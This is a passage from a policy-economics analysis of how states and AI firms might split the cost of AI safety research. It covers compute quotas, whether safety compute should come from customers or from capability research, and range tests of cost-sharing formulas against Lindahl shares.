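Rather than collect money, regulators could require each developer to use a minimum fraction of its computing for safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) cites several precedents. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, spread over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of computing for safety research and for customers, and a monthly limit on risk.

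A minimum share works like a tax on computing capacity that each developer pays to itself. A worried laboratory and a complacent one of the same size owe the same amount, whereas Lindahl's rule would charge the worried one more. Equal charges are an advantage when everyone's protection depends on the least careful developer. But governments contribute nothing, even though their citizens receive much of the benefit.

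Enforcement depends on telling different kinds of computing apart. As Gan notes, outsiders can detect and count computing power, and cloud companies can see whether a customer is training a model or running one. Safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research, and a developer short of safety computing would have good reason to relabel some of its capability research as safety research.

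### Who pays inside one firm

Gan asks whether a developer that has to do more safety research should take the computing power for it from customers or from capability research. This question concerns who bears the cost within one firm, not how much that firm should pay compared with other firms or states.

The model covers an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming top experts. At full speed, the laboratory uses 50% of its computing for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers, and the chance of permanently losing control of AI is 75%. Gan takes the risk figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and doesn't present them as estimates. A regulator tries to reduce the risk without delaying any advance by more than 12 months or cutting customers' service over the period by more than 11.5%.

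If all the computing for extra safety work comes out of customers' share at a constant rate, safety rises to 14.8% of computing and customers' share falls to 35.2%. This lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Doing more of the work early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows and because the computing is worth less to customers early on. The best such plan that Gan found starts by devoting more than a third of all computing to safety. Letting the regulator also cut capability research lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

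To compare the two sources, Gan considers moving one more percentage point of computing into safety under the constant plan. Taking it from capability research cuts the risk by 25% more than taking it from customers, since slower progress gives safety researchers more time. It also makes customers wait longer for better models. How much they lose by waiting depends on what happens once capability research ends:

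- If all the computing it frees can serve customers, delay is expensive. Taking the point from research costs customers 68% more service than taking it from them directly, so customers are the cheaper source.
- If none of it can, taking the point from research costs customers 6% less, so research is cheaper on both counts.

The two sources are equally good if customers end up with 63.5% of computing. Above that, customers should pay.

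The answer also changes if capability research starts with more than 64% of computing instead of 50%, because losing one percentage point then slows progress less. In that case, research should give up the computing, however much customers could use later. Anthropic's research share may already be above 64%. At most 27% of its spending on computing went to paying customers in the first half of 2026, which leaves at least 73% for everything else. But that remainder includes free users, internal use and some safety work, and Gan accepts that research's share could be below 64%.

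Gan's answer depends on how quickly extra service loses its value to customers. The baseline assumes that value rises with the square root of the amount of service. If value levels off faster, with the fourth root, capability research should always pay. If it levels off more slowly, with the power of three-quarters, customers should pay even if they can't use any of the freed computing. Gan treats this as a choice about how to value service, so the model is more useful for showing what the decision depends on than for making it. Changing the starting risk from 75% to 25% doesn't change which source is cheaper.

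In the four-actor example, Firm F could use this kind of comparison to decide how to cover its $2bn. The model includes what customers lose in service but not what they gain from a lower risk. Many of Firm F's customers also live in the three states, so they would both pay through their taxes and get worse service.

### Possible bases for a formula

A group of states and firms that wanted a permanent formula would probably choose a public statistic over each party's own valuation. To compare the options, suppose State A and State C have 60 million people each and State B has 120 million. Firm F and developers in State B each earn half of all AI revenue. State B has 60% of computing capacity, Firm F has 30% and State A has 10%. Incomes are the same as before. The shares of the cost, in percent, are:

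| Base | State A | State B | State C | Firm F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindahl | 50 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Equal shares | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Income | 30 | 60 | 9 | 1 |
| Population | 25 | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| AI revenue | 0 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Computing capacity | 10 | 60 | 0 | 30 |

Income measures ability to pay. It also tracks states' stakes fairly well if the value of a life rises in line with income, which is the assumption behind the estimates for four large economies. Governments can't easily falsify it for one agreement, since lenders, investors and other international bodies use the same figures. Firm F pays almost nothing when shares are based on income, because even a large company's income is tiny compared with a country's.

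The United Nations' scale of assessments starts from national income, discounts the bills of countries with low incomes or heavy debts, and caps any country's share at 22%. The discount is meant to reflect ability to pay, but it may also bring bills closer to Lindahl shares if the value of life rises faster than income. In that case, the cap would move the United States' bill further from its Lindahl share, because the country has roughly a quarter of the world's income. A 22% cap also requires at least five members, because four paying 22% each would cover only 88% of the cost.

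A state's population reflects its stake if every life counts equally, and population is hard to fake. But a formula based on population leaves out ability to pay, so State C would pay as much as State A on less than a third of the income. A company has no population, so Firm F would need a separate rule.

AI revenue is a rough guide to responsibility but a poor one to ability to pay because, as Ramzanali points out, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't make a profit. It is also the easiest base to manipulate. A company that builds AI into a larger product can argue about how much of the price is for the AI, and it can move sales to an affiliate. The House bill and New York's law both take affiliates into account. Even if companies reported AI revenue honestly, a formula based on it would charge nothing to a laboratory that trained a dangerous model but had no sales.

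Computing capacity is probably the best available measure of responsibility, because training a powerful model takes many chips, and chips are easier to count than sales. But a firm can rent chips in another country, a government can hide a military data centre, and some capacity is used for harmless work such as weather forecasting. The charge would also fall on computing used for safety research, and exempting that research would bring back the relabelling problem.

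Equal shares don't depend on a party's stake, ability to pay or responsibility. They require no data that parties could falsify, but parties can argue about who counts as a member. If State A and State C joined as a bloc with a single membership, they would together pay a third of the cost instead of half. Equal shares also do nothing to hold the leading developers and states to account, which Blomquist and colleagues consider essential in any shared effort on AI safety.

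None of these bases measures how likely a party thinks a catastrophe is, so State A's high estimate of the risk and State B's low one don't affect their bills.

### Testing a split when valuations are rough

Lindahl's rule can still help to judge a formula when nobody knows the valuations precisely. Suppose each actor's k in the example could be anywhere between half and double its stated value. State A's share is lowest when its own k is half as large and the other three are twice as large:

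5 / (5 + 10 + 6 + 4) = 20%

It is highest in the opposite case:

20 / (20 + 2.5 + 1.5 + 1) = 80%

The same calculation gives a range for each actor:

| Actor | Stated k | Possible k | Possible Lindahl share |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 10 | 5–20 | 20–80% |
| State B | 5 | 2.5–10 | 8–57% |
| State C | 3 | 1.5–6 | 4–41% |
| Firm F | 2 | 1–4 | 3–31% |

A split fails this range test if any actor's share is outside its range. The ranges are wide, but none includes zero, so any split in which an actor pays nothing fails. This rules out the voluntary outcome, where State A pays for everything, and the formulas based on population, AI revenue and computing capacity. The income formula fails because State B's 60% is slightly too high and Firm F's 1% is too low. Equal shares pass, since 25% is within all four ranges.

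However, the range test checks one actor at a time, so it can pass a split that no single set of valuations would produce. A pairwise test catches these cases by comparing two actors' payments. State A's k is at least 5 and Firm F's is at most 4, so State A should pay at least 1.25 times as much as Firm F. Equal shares narrowly fail this test because both actors pay the same amount.

In general, the ratio between two actors' payments must be between a quarter of and four times the ratio between their stated ks. A split that meets this condition for all six pairs of actors is the exact Lindahl split for some set of ks within the ranges, so a stricter test would require better information.

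Shares of 28, 25, 25 and 22 percent pass, for example, because k values of 5.04, 4.5, 4.5 and 3.96 would produce them. The earlier arrangement, in which State A pays for the first $10bn and the four states divide the rest, also passes, with overall shares of 75, 12.5, 7.5 and 5 percent. A formula that charges half the cost equally and half by income passes too, even though neither an equal split nor a split by income passes on its own. The test can therefore eliminate bad formulas, but it still leaves the states a wide range of shares to bargain over.

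The benchmark does better on the four large economies. If each valuation could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, India's Lindahl share, estimated earlier at 5%, could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. An equal split would charge India 25% and a split by population would charge it 40%, both well above that range.

The choice of range matters a lot. Doubling or halving is a modest range, given that AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the chance of extinction differ by a factor of about eight. If each k in the example could be wrong by a factor of ten, State A's share could be anything from 1% to 99%. Equal shares would pass the pairwise test once the ks could be wrong by a factor of 2.24, the square root of the fivefold ratio between State A's k and Firm F's. So the parties would argue over the ranges much as they would over the shares.

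On the other hand, the test may be too lenient because it treats the four errors as unrelated. If AI turned out to be twice as dangerous for everyone as the actors think, every k would double and the shares wouldn't change. Only errors that affect some actors more than others widen the true range of shares. If all the uncertainty were about a danger common to everyone, the only split to pass would be 50, 25, 15 and 10 percent.

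The rule against paying nothing also depends on the assumption that every k is positive. Doubling or halving a positive number leaves it positive, so neither can bring a share to zero. If Firm F might lose more from delayed products than it gains from protection, its range would have to extend below zero, and a split in which it paid nothing could pass.

Both tests apply only to the shares, not to the size of the budget. With these ranges, the ks could add up to between 10 and 40, so the efficient budget could be between $10bn and $40bn. A split that fails a test isn't necessarily unjust. Someone who believes polluters should pay would want Firm F and State B to cover the whole cost, however much the other two gain.

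In a negotiation, the tests would mainly help to show the assumptions behind a proposal. For instance, someone who defended equal shares as a Lindahl split would have to argue that State A's k is below 5 or that Firm F's is above 4.
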